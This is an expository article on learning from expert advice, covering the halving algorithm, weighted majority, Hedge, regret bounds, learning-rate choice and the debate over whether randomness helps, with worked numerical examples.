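# Learning whom to trust from track records: weighted majority, Hedge and their limits

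## What does it mean to learn whom to trust from a track record?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in machine learning, statistics and game theory. A decision maker answers a long series of questions, hearing from several advisers before each answer without initially knowing which of them are reliable. After each answer, the decision maker learns the correct one and sees how each adviser did. Methods for this problem use the advisers' track records to weight their advice, so that those who have done badly count for less. The best known methods are weighted majority and Hedge. Both have proofs that bound the decision maker's total errors in terms of those of whichever adviser turns out best, for every possible sequence of answers.

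The technical literature calls the advisers "experts", but the word implies no skill. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) uses the word for any source of predictions available as input. An expert can be a doctor, a forecasting model, a chatbot or a rule that always answers "yes".

### One round of advice

Take one person who has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one after another, with the help of ten advisers. Some of the ten are people and some are AI systems. One of them will err on 100 of the questions, fewer than any of the other nine, but at the start nobody knows which one that is. Each question makes up one round, and every round runs the same way:

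1. Each adviser answers yes or no.
2. The learner (the usual word for the decision maker) hears all ten answers and commits to one of her own.
3. The correct answer comes out.
4. The learner scores everybody: herself, the advisers she sided with and the ones she ignored.
5. She adjusts the weights and moves on to the next question.

Methods differ in how they carry out steps 2 and 5. In weighted majority, for example, she chooses the answer whose advisers have more total weight, and she multiplies the weight of each adviser who was wrong by a fixed factor below one.

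The learner does not need to know how the advisers arrive at their answers. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, use the example of daily rain forecasts, where the forecasters may study any measurements they like while the learner looks only at their forecasts and past scores. They point out that the same method would do almost as well on the stock market as the Wall Street expert with the best inside information, even though the learner has none of that information.

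Step 4 requires what the field calls full feedback, which means that after each round the learner can score every adviser, including those she did not follow. With yes-or-no questions, knowing the correct answer is enough to score all ten. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) gives stock prices as the standard case. An investor who bought one stock can still look up the next day how all the others performed. But a doctor who gives a patient one treatment never finds out how the alternatives would have worked on that patient. Feedback limited to the result of the option the learner chose is called bandit feedback.

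### Loss, regret and the best adviser in hindsight

A loss is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how bad a prediction or decision was in one round. For yes-or-no predictions, the natural choice is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the total loss is the number of errors. For probabilities, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance therefore loses 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it stays dry. This loss equals the chance of error for someone who predicts yes or no by tossing a coin biased to the stated probability.

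Losses can come from things other than predictions, such as bets. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) describes a gambler who is tired of losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet for him. Before each race he divides a fixed stake among them according to how well they have been doing, and his loss is the average of their losses, weighted by the shares he gave them. He wants to finish the season nearly as well off as if he had given every stake to the luckiest friend from the start.

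That friend is the best adviser in hindsight: the single adviser whose total loss over all rounds turns out lowest. Regret is the learner's distance from that adviser. Write L for the learner's total loss and Lᵢ for the total loss of adviser i. Then

regret = L − minᵢ Lᵢ

In the example, the second term is 100. If the learner errs on 150 questions, her regret is 50, or 0.05 per question. Suppose each of the other nine advisers errs on 300 questions. A person who picks one adviser at random on the first day and never switches can expect 280 errors, a regret of 180. Regret can also be negative. If the advisers err on different questions, a learner could combine their advice well enough to err only 90 times, which would give her a regret of −10.

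A method is called "no-regret" if its regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds increases. The name is a slight overstatement, because total regret can keep growing forever as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Because the best adviser is chosen in hindsight, luck also affects the comparison. Seldin works through a case in which every adviser's loss is a fair coin toss, so no adviser has any skill and no method can expect fewer than half the possible errors. With ten such advisers and 1,000 questions, each adviser can expect 500 errors, but the luckiest will typically make about 476. The learner can expect 500 whatever she does, so her regret is about 24 even though she made no avoidable mistake. If the losses are random, she can instead be compared with the adviser who is best on average, which removes this part of the regret. Without a model of chance,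 "best on average" has no meaning, and she can only be compared with the advisers' actual records.

### Why the yardstick is relative

No method can guarantee few errors outright if the correct answers may come in any order, although such a guarantee would be more useful. Suppose the learner follows a fixed rule without randomness, and an opponent who knows the rule sets the correct answers. The opponent can predict each of her answers and make the opposite one correct, so she errs on all 1,000 questions. If she guesses with a fair coin instead, she averages 500 errors on any sequence. No method can guarantee a lower average. If the correct answers themselves come from coin tosses, every method averages 500 errors, so each method must average at least 500 on some particular sequence.

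The best absolute guarantee is therefore one that a learner with no advisers could get by flipping a coin. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues dismiss this kind of analysis as fruitless and instead measure how far the learner falls behind the best adviser. If the pool of advisers is not too large, most sequences look random to the learner and to all the advisers. She does badly on those sequences, but so does the best adviser, so the gap between them stays small. The difficult sequences are those with a pattern that one adviser has detected, because she has to notice early that this adviser is doing well and start following that adviser.

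A relative guarantee is only as good as the pool of advisers, because the method weights the advisers it is given and does not find better ones. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) distinguishes relative from absolute results. Relative results give the learner's errors as a function of the advisers' errors and require no knowledge of the subject. Absolute results put a number on her errors, but to get one the theorist has to assume something about the questions and then choose a pool that suits them. If the best of the ten advisers had erred on 450 questions, a learner with almost no regret would still have done little better than a coin.

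A learner can be sure of doing nearly as well as the best adviser only if she is somewhat unpredictable, or states probabilities where the scoring allows it. If one adviser always says yes and another always says no, the opponent can still make a learner with a fixed rule wrong 1,000 times. One of the two advisers must be right at least 500 of those times, so her regret is at least 500. *Conditional Universal Consistency*, a paper on learning in games, notes that every rule that keeps up with the best fixed choice against every opponent must randomise in at least some situations.

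### What the guarantees assume about the world

A statistician would normally assume that each adviser has a fixed chance of error and that the rounds are independent, then treat the record as a sample from which to estimate that chance. Under this model, an adviser who has erred on 10% of many questions will probably err on about 10% of the next batch. The worst-case theory drops these assumptions. *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) says that the source of the outcomes may be deterministic, random or "even a clever and deceitful Adversary".

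The adversary is a proof device: a bound that holds for every sequence must hold for the worst one, and it is convenient to imagine an opponent choosing it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let this opponent choose the advisers' predictions as well as the outcomes, which strengthens the result. The same regret bound holds if the ten advisers copy one another, if some collude, or if one answers flawlessly for 500 rounds to build trust and then lies. In the last case, the best adviser in hindsight may be one with a steady but unremarkable record.

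Seldin's examples illustrate when the caution is useful. Weather and the results of medical treatments are uncertain but not adversarial. Spammers change their messages to get past the filter, so yesterday's messages are a poor sample of tomorrow's. The stock market is an intermediate case because it does not react to a small investor, but other investors exploit any regularity until it disappears.

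Because the worst-case theory assumes nothing about how outcomes arise, it cannot support a forecast about any adviser. If an AI system has been right on 900 of 1,000 questions, nothing in the theory makes it likely to be right on question 1,001. That conclusion requires the further assumption that the future resembles the past in the relevant way. The theory does guarantee that, however the answers come, the learner's total record will not be far behind that of her best adviser by the end. This is often enough for someone who must keep choosing anyway, but it is close to useless for someone about to stake everything on one answer.

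"No assumptions" also applies only to the outcomes. Freund and Schapire require losses to stay within fixed limits, so that one round cannot ruin the learner. The protocol further requires that the pool of advisers stays the same, that every adviser speaks in every round, and that the correct answer arrives before the next question. In ordinary life, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

A subtler difficulty arises when outcomes react to the learner. Seldin distinguishes an opponent who fixes all losses before the first round from one who adapts to the learner's moves. Freund and Schapire's bound holds even against the adaptive kind. But an adviser's total loss then reflects only the history that took place. If the learner had followed that adviser from the start, the opponent might have responded differently, and regret does not measure what would have happened in that case.

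### When competence is already known

An older, similar problem with a different solution is how to weight advisers' votes when the learner knows from the start how good each adviser is, and so has nothing to learn. For independent advisers and yes-or-no questions with both answers equally likely beforehand, the optimal weight for an adviser who is right with probability p is log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds weight.

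A vote can be very accurate even when all advisers have equal weight. Seldin asks his students to prove that if advisers err independently, each slightly less than half the time, the error rate of a majority vote approaches zero as the pool grows. Even nine independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right about 90% of the time, as often as the best adviser in the running example.

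The result depends heavily on the advisers' errors being independent. Nine copies of one AI model make the same errors, so if each is right 70% of the time, their majority is too. Dependence can also help. If three advisers each err on a different third of the questions, two of them are right on every question, so the majority never errs. Someone who knows how accurate the advisers are and how their errors depend on one another can therefore calculate the accuracy of the group, which is sometimes far above that of any member. Someone with ten unfamiliar advisers knows neither. Learning from their track record doesn't require this knowledge, but it provides only a comparison with the best single adviser.

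### A short history

The statistician James Hannan spent part of the Second World War as a weather forecaster for the US Army Air Force in India and China. He and his fellow forecasters came to search old records for days that matched the present one, then forecast whatever had usually followed (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). In 1957 he published a related rule for repeated games. At each stage the player makes a good reply to a smoothed version of the opponent's past moves, and in the long run does about as well on average as someone who knew the overall frequencies of those moves in advance. *Conditional Universal Consistency* credits David Blackwell (1956) and Hannan with the first rules that had this property. Few people absorbed the details of Hannan's paper, partly because of its cryptic style, according to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, and computer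 scientists rediscovered the result in the 1990s. Game theorists now call a no-regret method "Hannan consistent".

Computer scientists had meanwhile taken a different approach to the problem. In the early 1970s Barzdin and Freivalds studied schemes that follow the majority of the prediction rules that have not yet been wrong, which works as long as one rule in the pool is perfect. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm lowers a rule's weight after a mistake instead of discarding the rule, so a good rule can still contribute after an error. Vovk published a closely related algorithm in 1990, with a bound that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues later matched and turned into explicit tuning instructions. Freund and Schapire extended weighted majority to any bounded loss and named the result Hedge.

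These methods are good but not exactly optimal, and the optimum is still partly unknown. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that, over many rounds, an opponent does best by ranking the advisers on their record and then tossing a coin to decide whether those in odd or even places gain ground. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, complete a series of results that confirm this for up to four advisers and refute it for five or more. They prove that with six or more advisers, no fixed choice of ranks is best in every situation. They do not identify the opponent's best strategy for pools of that size, such as the ten advisers in the example.

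## How does weighted majority work, and how many mistakes can it make?

The simplest way to use a group of advisers is to follow the majority every time. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, points out that the majority can be wrong on every question while one adviser is right on all of them. To guard against this, the learner has to consider each adviser's record so far.

### When one adviser is never wrong

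Suppose that one of N advisers never errs, though the learner doesn't know which. She can then dismiss an adviser for good after a single error and follow the majority of those who remain. Computer scientists call this rule the halving algorithm. Whenever she errs, at least half of the remaining advisers voted for the wrong answer, so at least half of them go. After M mistakes no more than N/2^M advisers remain. The perfect adviser is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore

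M ≤ log₂ N

With ten advisers she makes at most 3 mistakes, however many questions there are. With a thousand advisers the limit is 9, and with a million it is 19.

Littlestone and Warmuth prove that for any rule that doesn't use randomness, there is some pool of N advisers with which it makes at least log₂ N mistakes, rounded down. Suppose there are eight advisers, and an opponent sets the correct answers. On the first question, four advisers say yes and four say no, and the opponent picks whichever answer the learner didn't. Four advisers still have a clean record. They split two against two on the second question, and the two who are right disagree on the third. The opponent does the same each time, so the learner makes three mistakes while one adviser is right on every question.

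The halving algorithm fails if no adviser is perfect. In the running example, even the best adviser errs on 100 of the 1,000 questions. If those errors are evenly spaced, the learner dismisses her best adviser at question 10. Once all ten advisers have erred, she has nobody left to follow, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that this typically happens quite soon.

She could bring back all ten advisers whenever none are left, but she would lose what she had learned about them. Each time, she may make four mistakes before all ten are gone, while the best adviser may have made only one. Over the whole series, she could make just over 400 mistakes, compared with the best adviser's 100.

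She could also dismiss advisers at their K-th error instead of their first. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) gives this rule a mistake bound proportional to K log N, provided that some adviser errs fewer than K times, and compares it with the K + log N of weighted majority. The bound is larger because an adviser with K − 1 errors still has a full vote. Dismissing half of the pool can take a number of mistakes proportional to K, and the pool may have to halve log₂ N times. The paper still uses such a rule because it needs no separate record for each adviser, so it can run on pools too large to list.

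### Lowering weights instead of dismissing advisers

In weighted majority, the learner chooses a penalty factor b between 0 and 1 and gives every adviser a starting weight of 1. In each round she gives the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight, then multiplies by b the weight of every adviser who was wrong. An adviser with e errors therefore has weight b^e, regardless of when the errors happened.

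If b is 0, this is the halving algorithm. In Littlestone and Warmuth's original version, the learner changes the weights only after she gets a question wrong, and their mistake bounds hold for both versions.

The table follows four advisers, A to D, through five rounds with b = ½.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D | Advice of A, B, C, D | Weight for yes / no | Learner's answer | Correct answer | Total weight afterwards |
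|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | no, yes, yes, yes | 3 / 1 | yes | no | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1, ½, ½, ½ | yes, yes, no, no | 1.5 / 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 1, ½, ¼, ¼ | yes, no, yes, no | 1.25 / 0.75 | yes | yes | 1.625 |
| 4 | 1, ¼, ¼, ⅛ | no, yes, yes, yes | 0.625 / 1 | no | no | 1.3125 |
| 5 | 1, ⅛, ⅛, 1/16 | yes, no, no, yes | 1.0625 / 0.25 | yes | no | 0.78125 |

Each adviser gives the same advice in round 4 as in round 1, with A alone against the other three. In round 1 the three outvote A and the learner errs. By round 4 their combined weight is 0.625, less than A's, so she sides with A and is right. In round 5 she follows A again, and both are wrong. She finishes with two errors, while A has one, B and C have three each, and D has five.

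Making twice as many mistakes as the best adviser is a poor result, but five rounds are too few to judge by. Sauerwald (2022), in *Online Learning with Experts*, works through a similar table with three advisers and ten rounds, where the learner makes five mistakes and the best adviser makes three. He warns against drawing conclusions from such a small example.

### Why the number of mistakes is limited

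The proof of the mistake bound follows a single number, the total weight W of all the advisers. At the start W equals N.

Every mistake shrinks W by at least a fixed factor. When the learner errs, the advisers who were wrong hold at least half of the total weight, since otherwise she would have given the other answer. The penalty reduces their share to b times what it was, so the new total is at most W/2 + bW/2, which is W(1+b)/2. When she is right, W may fall but cannot rise. After M mistakes, then,

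W ≤ N · ((1+b)/2)^M

The best adviser's weight sets a floor. If that adviser has made m errors, its weight is b^m, and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts:

W ≥ b^m

A learner who made very many mistakes while the best adviser made few would push the total below this floor, which is impossible. Putting the two inequalities together gives b^m ≤ N · ((1+b)/2)^M. Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

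M ≤ (m ln(1/b) + ln N) / ln(2/(1+b))

With b = ½, each mistake removes at least a quarter of the total weight, and the bound becomes

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N)

In the running example, m is 100 and log₂ 10 is about 3.3, so the learner makes at most about 249 mistakes. By then the total weight has fallen from 10 to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weight of the best adviser after 100 mistakes. One more mistake by the learner would take the total below that weight, which is impossible because the total includes it.

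That is 149 more mistakes than the best adviser makes, but still fewer than the 280 a person can expect to make by picking one adviser at random and never switching. The guarantee stays the same even if the other nine advisers err 900 times each, or if they conspire.

The figure of 249 is an upper limit for the least favourable sequence, so the learner may make far fewer errors. Suppose the advisers err randomly and independently, the best 10% of the time and the others 30%. After 100 questions the best adviser would have made about 20 fewer errors than a typical rival and would have about a million times the rival's weight. From then on the learner would in effect copy the best adviser and finish with close to 100 errors.

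### How harsh should the penalty be?

A harsh penalty lets a few errors silence a good adviser, while a mild one leaves poor advisers with their votes for too long. For the running example the general formula gives these limits:

| Penalty factor b | Most mistakes the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 389 |
| 0.5 | 249 |
| 0.75 | 233 |
| 0.9 | 250 |
| 0.99 | 660 |

Sauerwald gives a looser bound that makes the trade-off easier to see. If the learner removes a fraction δ of an adviser's weight for each error, with δ at most ½, she makes no more than 2(1+δ)m + (2 ln N)/δ mistakes. A small δ brings the first term close to 2m but increases the second. With δ = ¼ (equivalent to b = 0.75), this bound allows 268 mistakes, compared with 233 under the exact formula.

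The best penalty depends on m, which the learner doesn't know until the end. In *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994) assume that she knows an upper limit on m. With a penalty tuned to that limit, weighted majority makes at most 2m + 2√(m ln N) + log₂ N mistakes, or about 234 in the example. Without a known limit, she can guess one, then double it and start again whenever every adviser has exceeded it. In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) note that such doubling tricks remove the need to know m.

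The b that minimises the bound doesn't always minimise mistakes. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a case with three advisers in which the formula sets the penalty factor close to 1 when m is large. With such a mild penalty, two poor advisers can outvote a good one. Any b between 0 and ½ does better, because an adviser who is one error ahead of both the others then outweighs them together. The learner then makes at most 2m + 1 mistakes, and no rule without randomness can guarantee fewer. If m is 100, this limit is 201, compared with about 222 for the tuned formula.

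The same paper improves on weighted majority by going back to the halving algorithm. Suppose the learner knows that some adviser will make at most k errors. She replaces each adviser with a large set of imaginary variants, each of which reverses the adviser's answers on a different set of up to k questions and repeats them on the rest. One variant of the best adviser reverses exactly the answers that the adviser gets wrong and is therefore perfect, so the halving algorithm works on the enlarged pool. She only has to count how many of each adviser's variants have made no mistakes so far, and she uses that count as the adviser's weight. The counts are sums of binomial coefficients, hence the name "binomial weights".

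The learner therefore makes at most q mistakes, where q is the largest number of fair coin tosses that has at least a 1/N chance of producing k heads or fewer. For ten advisers and k = 100, q is about 220. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this bound is within one mistake of the best that any rule without randomness can guarantee, but only for pools of advisers that are enormous compared with k.

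### Why a fixed rule cannot avoid the factor of two

All of these bounds allow the learner to make more than twice as many mistakes as the best adviser. Setting the weights differently can't guarantee less than twice as many. If one adviser always says yes and the other always says no, an opponent who knows the learner's rule can make her wrong on all of 1,000 questions, while the better adviser is wrong on at most 500.

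Littlestone and Warmuth combine this trick with the earlier one of splitting the pool. With ten advisers, the opponent can take a group of eight with clean records and reduce it to two in two questions, making the learner err both times. He then asks 201 questions on which those two disagree, and the learner errs on every one, for a total of 203 mistakes. One of the two advisers errs on at most 100 of these questions. In the running example, the best possible guarantee for a fixed rule therefore lies between 203 mistakes and the 220 or so of binomial weights.

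The factor of two matters most when even the best adviser is mediocre. Filmus and colleagues point out that doubling an error rate of 25% gives 50%, which anyone can get by guessing. In the example, if the best adviser erred on 250 of the 1,000 questions, no fixed rule could guarantee fewer than 503 mistakes. The simple version with b = ½ can no longer guarantee beating a coin flip once the best adviser makes about 204 errors.

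The opponent exploits close votes. If 51% of the weight is behind the wrong answer, the learner gives that answer with certainty. A learner who instead chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, avoids the factor of two, and Hedge builds on that idea.

### Several good advisers and very large pools

The proof used only one adviser's weight as the floor. If k advisers each make at most m errors, the total weight cannot fall below k · b^m, and Littlestone and Warmuth obtain the same bound with N/k in place of N. With b = ½ it becomes

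M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂(N/k))

Only the proportion of good advisers matters here. If half the pool is good, the logarithm is 1, whether the pool has ten members or ten million. A learner can therefore double her pool without weakening the guarantee, as long as the proportion of good advisers does not fall.

Littlestone and Warmuth show that m can be the average number of errors in any group of k advisers, so the advisers in the group don't have to be equally good. The learner doesn't need to identify the group. The bound holds for every group at once, so her mistakes are limited by the lowest bound that any group gives.

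Having several good advisers lowers the bound most when the pool is large and the good advisers seldom err. With 1,000 advisers, the bound is 36 mistakes if one of them makes 5 errors, and 20 if 100 of them make only 5 errors each. The improvement is slight in the running example, where five advisers as good as the best would lower the bound from 249 to about 243. More good advisers never bring the bound below 2.41m, because in the worst case they all err on the same questions.

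Poor advisers, however, do little damage. Adding 990 useless advisers to the original ten raises the limit from 249 mistakes to 265. With a million advisers in total it is 289, and with a billion it is 313. Someone who floods the pool with copies of a bad adviser therefore gains very little against a learner who weights advisers by their track records.

With b = ½, doubling the pool adds 1 to log₂ N, and each error fewer by the best adviser subtracts 1 from m. Doubling the pool therefore lowers the limit on the learner's mistakes if at least one newcomer will make at least two fewer errors than the present best adviser. For instance, the learner could give every adviser an imaginary opposite who says no whenever the original says yes. This adds at most 2.41 mistakes to the limit and lets her make use of an adviser like D in the table, who was wrong every time and whose opposite would have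 been perfect.

Littlestone and Warmuth therefore recommend collecting a large pool of candidate methods for a task and combining them with weighted majority. But it takes enough questions to tell the good methods in a large pool from the lucky ones. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible sequences of answers, and a pool of that size could contain an adviser for each sequence. One of them would be right on all twenty questions purely by luck. Even the halving algorithm would then guarantee nothing, because its limit of log₂ N mistakes would be 20, the same as the number of questions.

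The number of mistakes grows slowly with the size of the pool, but the learner has to hear and score every adviser in every round, so the work grows in proportion to the pool. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) cites proofs that the best possible regret requires memory roughly proportional to the number of advisers. Some methods use very little memory, but their regret grows with about the square root of the number of advisers instead of its logarithm.

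The learner can also start with unequal weights if she has reason to trust some advisers more than others. The bound for any one adviser then replaces log N with the logarithm of the ratio of the total starting weight to that adviser's starting weight. Unequal weights let her handle even an infinite list of advisers. She could not succeed if she trusted them all equally. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains that an opponent could keep making her choices bad while reserving an untried option that was always good.

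Littlestone and Warmuth instead give the i-th adviser a starting weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights (½, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. With b = ½, the learner makes at most 2.41(mᵢ + log₂(i(i+1))) mistakes for every i, where mᵢ is the number of errors adviser i makes. If the best adviser makes 100 errors, the limit is 243 when that adviser is first on the list and 289 when it is thousandth. The second limit is the same as for a pool of a million advisers with equal starting weights. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses the same unequal weights and the same argument about the total weight.

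Infinitely many weights can't be stored, so Littlestone and Warmuth's practical version starts with a short list of advisers and adds more as the learner makes mistakes. With the weights above, the list grows exponentially with the number of mistakes. If each adviser's starting weight is half the previous one's, the list grows roughly linearly, but the number of mistakes the learner may make in finding adviser i then rises in proportion to i instead of its logarithm.

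## How does Hedge come close to the best adviser, and can any method do better?

Hedge uses the same kind of weights as weighted majority, but instead of taking a vote, the learner follows one adviser, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. A narrow majority therefore no longer determines the answer.

### Following advisers in proportion to their weights

In Hedge, an adviser whose total loss so far is Lᵢ has the weight

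wᵢ = e^(−ηLᵢ)

The learning rate η (the Greek letter eta) sets how sharply a loss reduces a weight. With yes-or-no questions, each error multiplies the weight by e^(−η), which is equivalent to the penalty factor b in weighted majority. A learning rate of 0.69 halves the weight at each error. Losses can also lie between 0 and 1, and a loss of 0.5 reduces the weight less than an error does.

In round 4 of the earlier table, weighted majority followed adviser A because A's weight of 1 exceeded the other three advisers' combined weight of 0.625. Hedge gives A's answer with probability 1/1.625, or about 62%.

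The random choice protects the learner in close rounds. Suppose b is ½ and slightly more than half of the weight is behind the wrong answer. The total weight falls by only about a quarter under either method, but she is certain to err with weighted majority and errs only about half the time with Hedge. In a blog post also titled *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the computer scientist Avrim Blum's explanation that randomness "dilutes the worst case".

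Freund and Schapire prove that if the best adviser makes m errors, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most

(m ln(1/b) + ln N) / (1 − b)

The bound for weighted majority has the same numerator as Hedge's, but its denominator is ln(2/(1+b)) instead of 1 − b. When the penalty is mild, this denominator is little more than half of Hedge's, which is where the factor of two comes from. In the running example with b = ½, the bounds are 143 expected mistakes for Hedge and 249 mistakes for weighted majority.

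With some losses, the learner can average the advice instead of drawing an adviser at random. If two advisers with equal weights put the chance of rain at 20% and 80%, she can say 50%. Under squared error she then loses 0.25 whether or not it rains, while the two advisers lose 0.34 on average. Freund and Schapire point out that this works for any convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the predictions' losses. Their examples include guessing the position of a point, with the distance from the true position as the loss. A learner who averages has the same guarantee as one who draws at random, but it covers her actual loss as well as her expected loss.

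### Why the regret is limited

The proof again follows the total weight W, which starts at N. After each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−η × loss) over the advisers. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits this average when all losses lie between 0 and 1:

ln(W after the round / W before it) ≤ −η × (learner's expected loss in the round) + η²/8

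The first term on the right links the fall in weight to the learner's own loss, because she follows the advisers in proportion to their weights. The second term accounts for differences among the advisers' losses. It is close to η²/2 times the variance of those losses, and that variance is at most ¼ because each loss lies between 0 and 1.

Adding up T rounds gives a ceiling, where L is the learner's total expected loss:

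ln W ≤ ln N − ηL + η²T/8

The best adviser's weight is again the floor. If that adviser's total loss is L*, then W is at least e^(−ηL*), so ln W ≥ −ηL*. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by η gives

L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8

The first term is the price of starting without knowing who is good, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the price of reacting to losses that may mean nothing, and a higher learning rate increases it. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

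η = √(8 ln N / T)

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) uses exactly this rate. The bound then becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With ten advisers and 1,000 questions, η is about 0.136, so each error cuts an adviser's weight by about 13%. Each term of the bound is about 17, so the regret is at most 34. If the best adviser errs 100 times, the learner can expect at most about 134 mistakes. For a fixed sequence of advice and answers, the standard deviation of her actual total is at most about 11, so she would rarely make more than 160.

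The limit on regret per question falls as the series gets longer. Over 1,000 questions it is 0.034. Over 100,000 questions the limit on total regret is 339, or 0.0034 per question.

### Setting the learning rate

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains the trade-off by comparing two extreme cases. In one of them, one option always yields a reward and the other never does. A similar comparison with two advisers and 1,000 questions shows how much harm a poor choice of η can do. In the first case, one adviser is always right and the other always wrong. In the second, A is wrong on every odd-numbered question and B on every even-numbered one.

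| Learning rate | Expected regret if one adviser is always right | Expected regret if the two take turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 93 | 1 |
| 0.075 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 90 |

When the advisers take turns erring, they have made equally many errors before each odd question. Before each even question, B has made one fewer error than A, so the learner gives B more weight just before B errs. A high learning rate increases that weight further. At the tuned rate for two advisers, about 0.075, her regret in each case is about half of what the bound allows.

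The formula for η requires the learner to know the number of rounds in advance. If she doesn't, she can lower the rate as she goes. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on combining macroeconomic forecasts, describes "decreasing Hedge", which sets η in round t to a constant times √(ln N / t). With a constant of 2, regret is still at worst proportional to √(T ln N), though the limit in the running example rises moderately, from 34 to about 48. According to the paper, a constant of 2 may be too cautious when nobody is working against the learner.

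### Does randomness really help?

In his post, Yudkowsky disputes that randomness improves the learner's predictions. If a deck is 70% blue cards and 30% red, a gambler who always bets on blue wins 70% of the time, while one who bets on blue 70% of the time and on red otherwise wins only 58%. Hedge resembles the second gambler. Yudkowsky also rules out the explanation that random choices help the learner explore. She sees every adviser's result whatever she does, so the weights develop in the same way whether or not she chooses at random.

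Yudkowsky concludes that the random version's advantage comes from assuming an opponent who can foresee everything the learner does except her random draws. Even if she made her draws with a quantum device, an opponent with a copy of its output could make her err as often as before. He adds that a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a method makes fewer errors, since two methods with bounds of 1,000 and 100 errors might both make eight. He predicts that weighted majority should beat the random version on real problems, which seldom involve such an opponent, as long as some advisers do better than chance.

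Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the discussion below the post. He agreed that randomness never helps if the probabilities of the different inputs are known, because at least one of the fixed strategies in any random mixture does as well as the mixture's average. But he defended worst-case analysis by saying that theorists don't presume to know those probabilities. In one of his examples, exactly a quarter of the bits in a string of n bits are ones, all in the same half, and the task is to say which half. Someone who checks the bits in a fixed order may need to look at n/4 + 1 of them, or 251 if n is 1,000. Checking bits at random takes about four tries on average to find a one, however the string is arranged.

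Yudkowsky wanted theorists to replace the phrase "worst case" with a description of an opponent who can read everything in the learner's mind except the "bits designated 'random'". He did not dispute the mathematics. Another commenter simulated independent advisers and found that the random version did worse on average.

If a share q of the weight is behind the wrong answer in a round, Hedge errs with probability q, while weighted majority errs if q is above ½ and is right if q is below ½. With the same weights, weighted majority therefore makes at most twice Hedge's expected number of mistakes, and it may make far fewer. If q is 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, weighted majority makes no mistakes and Hedge makes about 100. In the five-round table of the previous section, weighted majority made two mistakes, while random draws with the same weights would have produced 2.7 on average.

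The running example also favours the weighted majority if the advisers err randomly and independently, the best 10% of the time and the others 30%. With η at 0.136, a learner who draws advisers at random in proportion to their weights can expect about 118 mistakes, and one who follows the weighted majority about 100. Yudkowsky's prediction is right in cases like this, and Hedge does better only when many rounds are close and the narrow majority is wrong.

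Even a human opponent can produce such rounds. *The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay that mostly sides with Aaronson, gives the example of someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a better player and can stop losing by playing at random. The essay also makes an engineering argument for worst-case guarantees, which don't depend on how the inputs are distributed. Software that works only if its inputs follow a certain probability distribution is hard to reuse, and nobody can check from a single input whether the condition holds.

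A commenter in a later discussion, *Can noise have power?* (2014), distinguishes three environments: one that is indifferent to the learner, one with an opponent who knows the learner's method but not her random draws, and one with an opponent who knows both. The third can happen in practice because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation. Another commenter recalls a rock-paper-scissors contest between programs in which one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and beat its next throw. In the same thread, Yudkowsky accepts randomness as a sensible defence against an actual adversary.

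Someone weighing advice will usually do better to follow the weighted majority, unless an opponent gains from her errors and can arrange close votes. If she can state probabilities or averages, whether she has such an opponent hardly matters, because the guarantee then holds even against one who knows everything about her method.

### Why no method can guarantee much less

An opponent can force regret on any learner, without knowing her method, by tossing a fair coin to decide each answer and each adviser's prediction. As in the earlier coin-tossing case, her expected regret is then the luckiest adviser's expected lead over the average, so at least one sequence of tosses must give her at least that much regret.

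The number of errors an adviser makes has a standard deviation of √T/2. In a large pool, the luckiest of N advisers has an error count about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the average. Multiplying the two gives a gap of √(T ln N / 2), which equals Hedge's upper bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the ratio between the best possible guarantee and this formula approaches 1 as both the pool and the number of rounds grow.

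For small pools of advisers, there is some gap between the lower limit on any method's regret and the upper limit that Hedge guarantees. With ten advisers and 1,000 questions, coin tossing forces a regret of about 24 on any method, while Hedge guarantees at most 34. With 1,000 advisers and a very long series of questions, the lower limit reaches 87% of the upper one.

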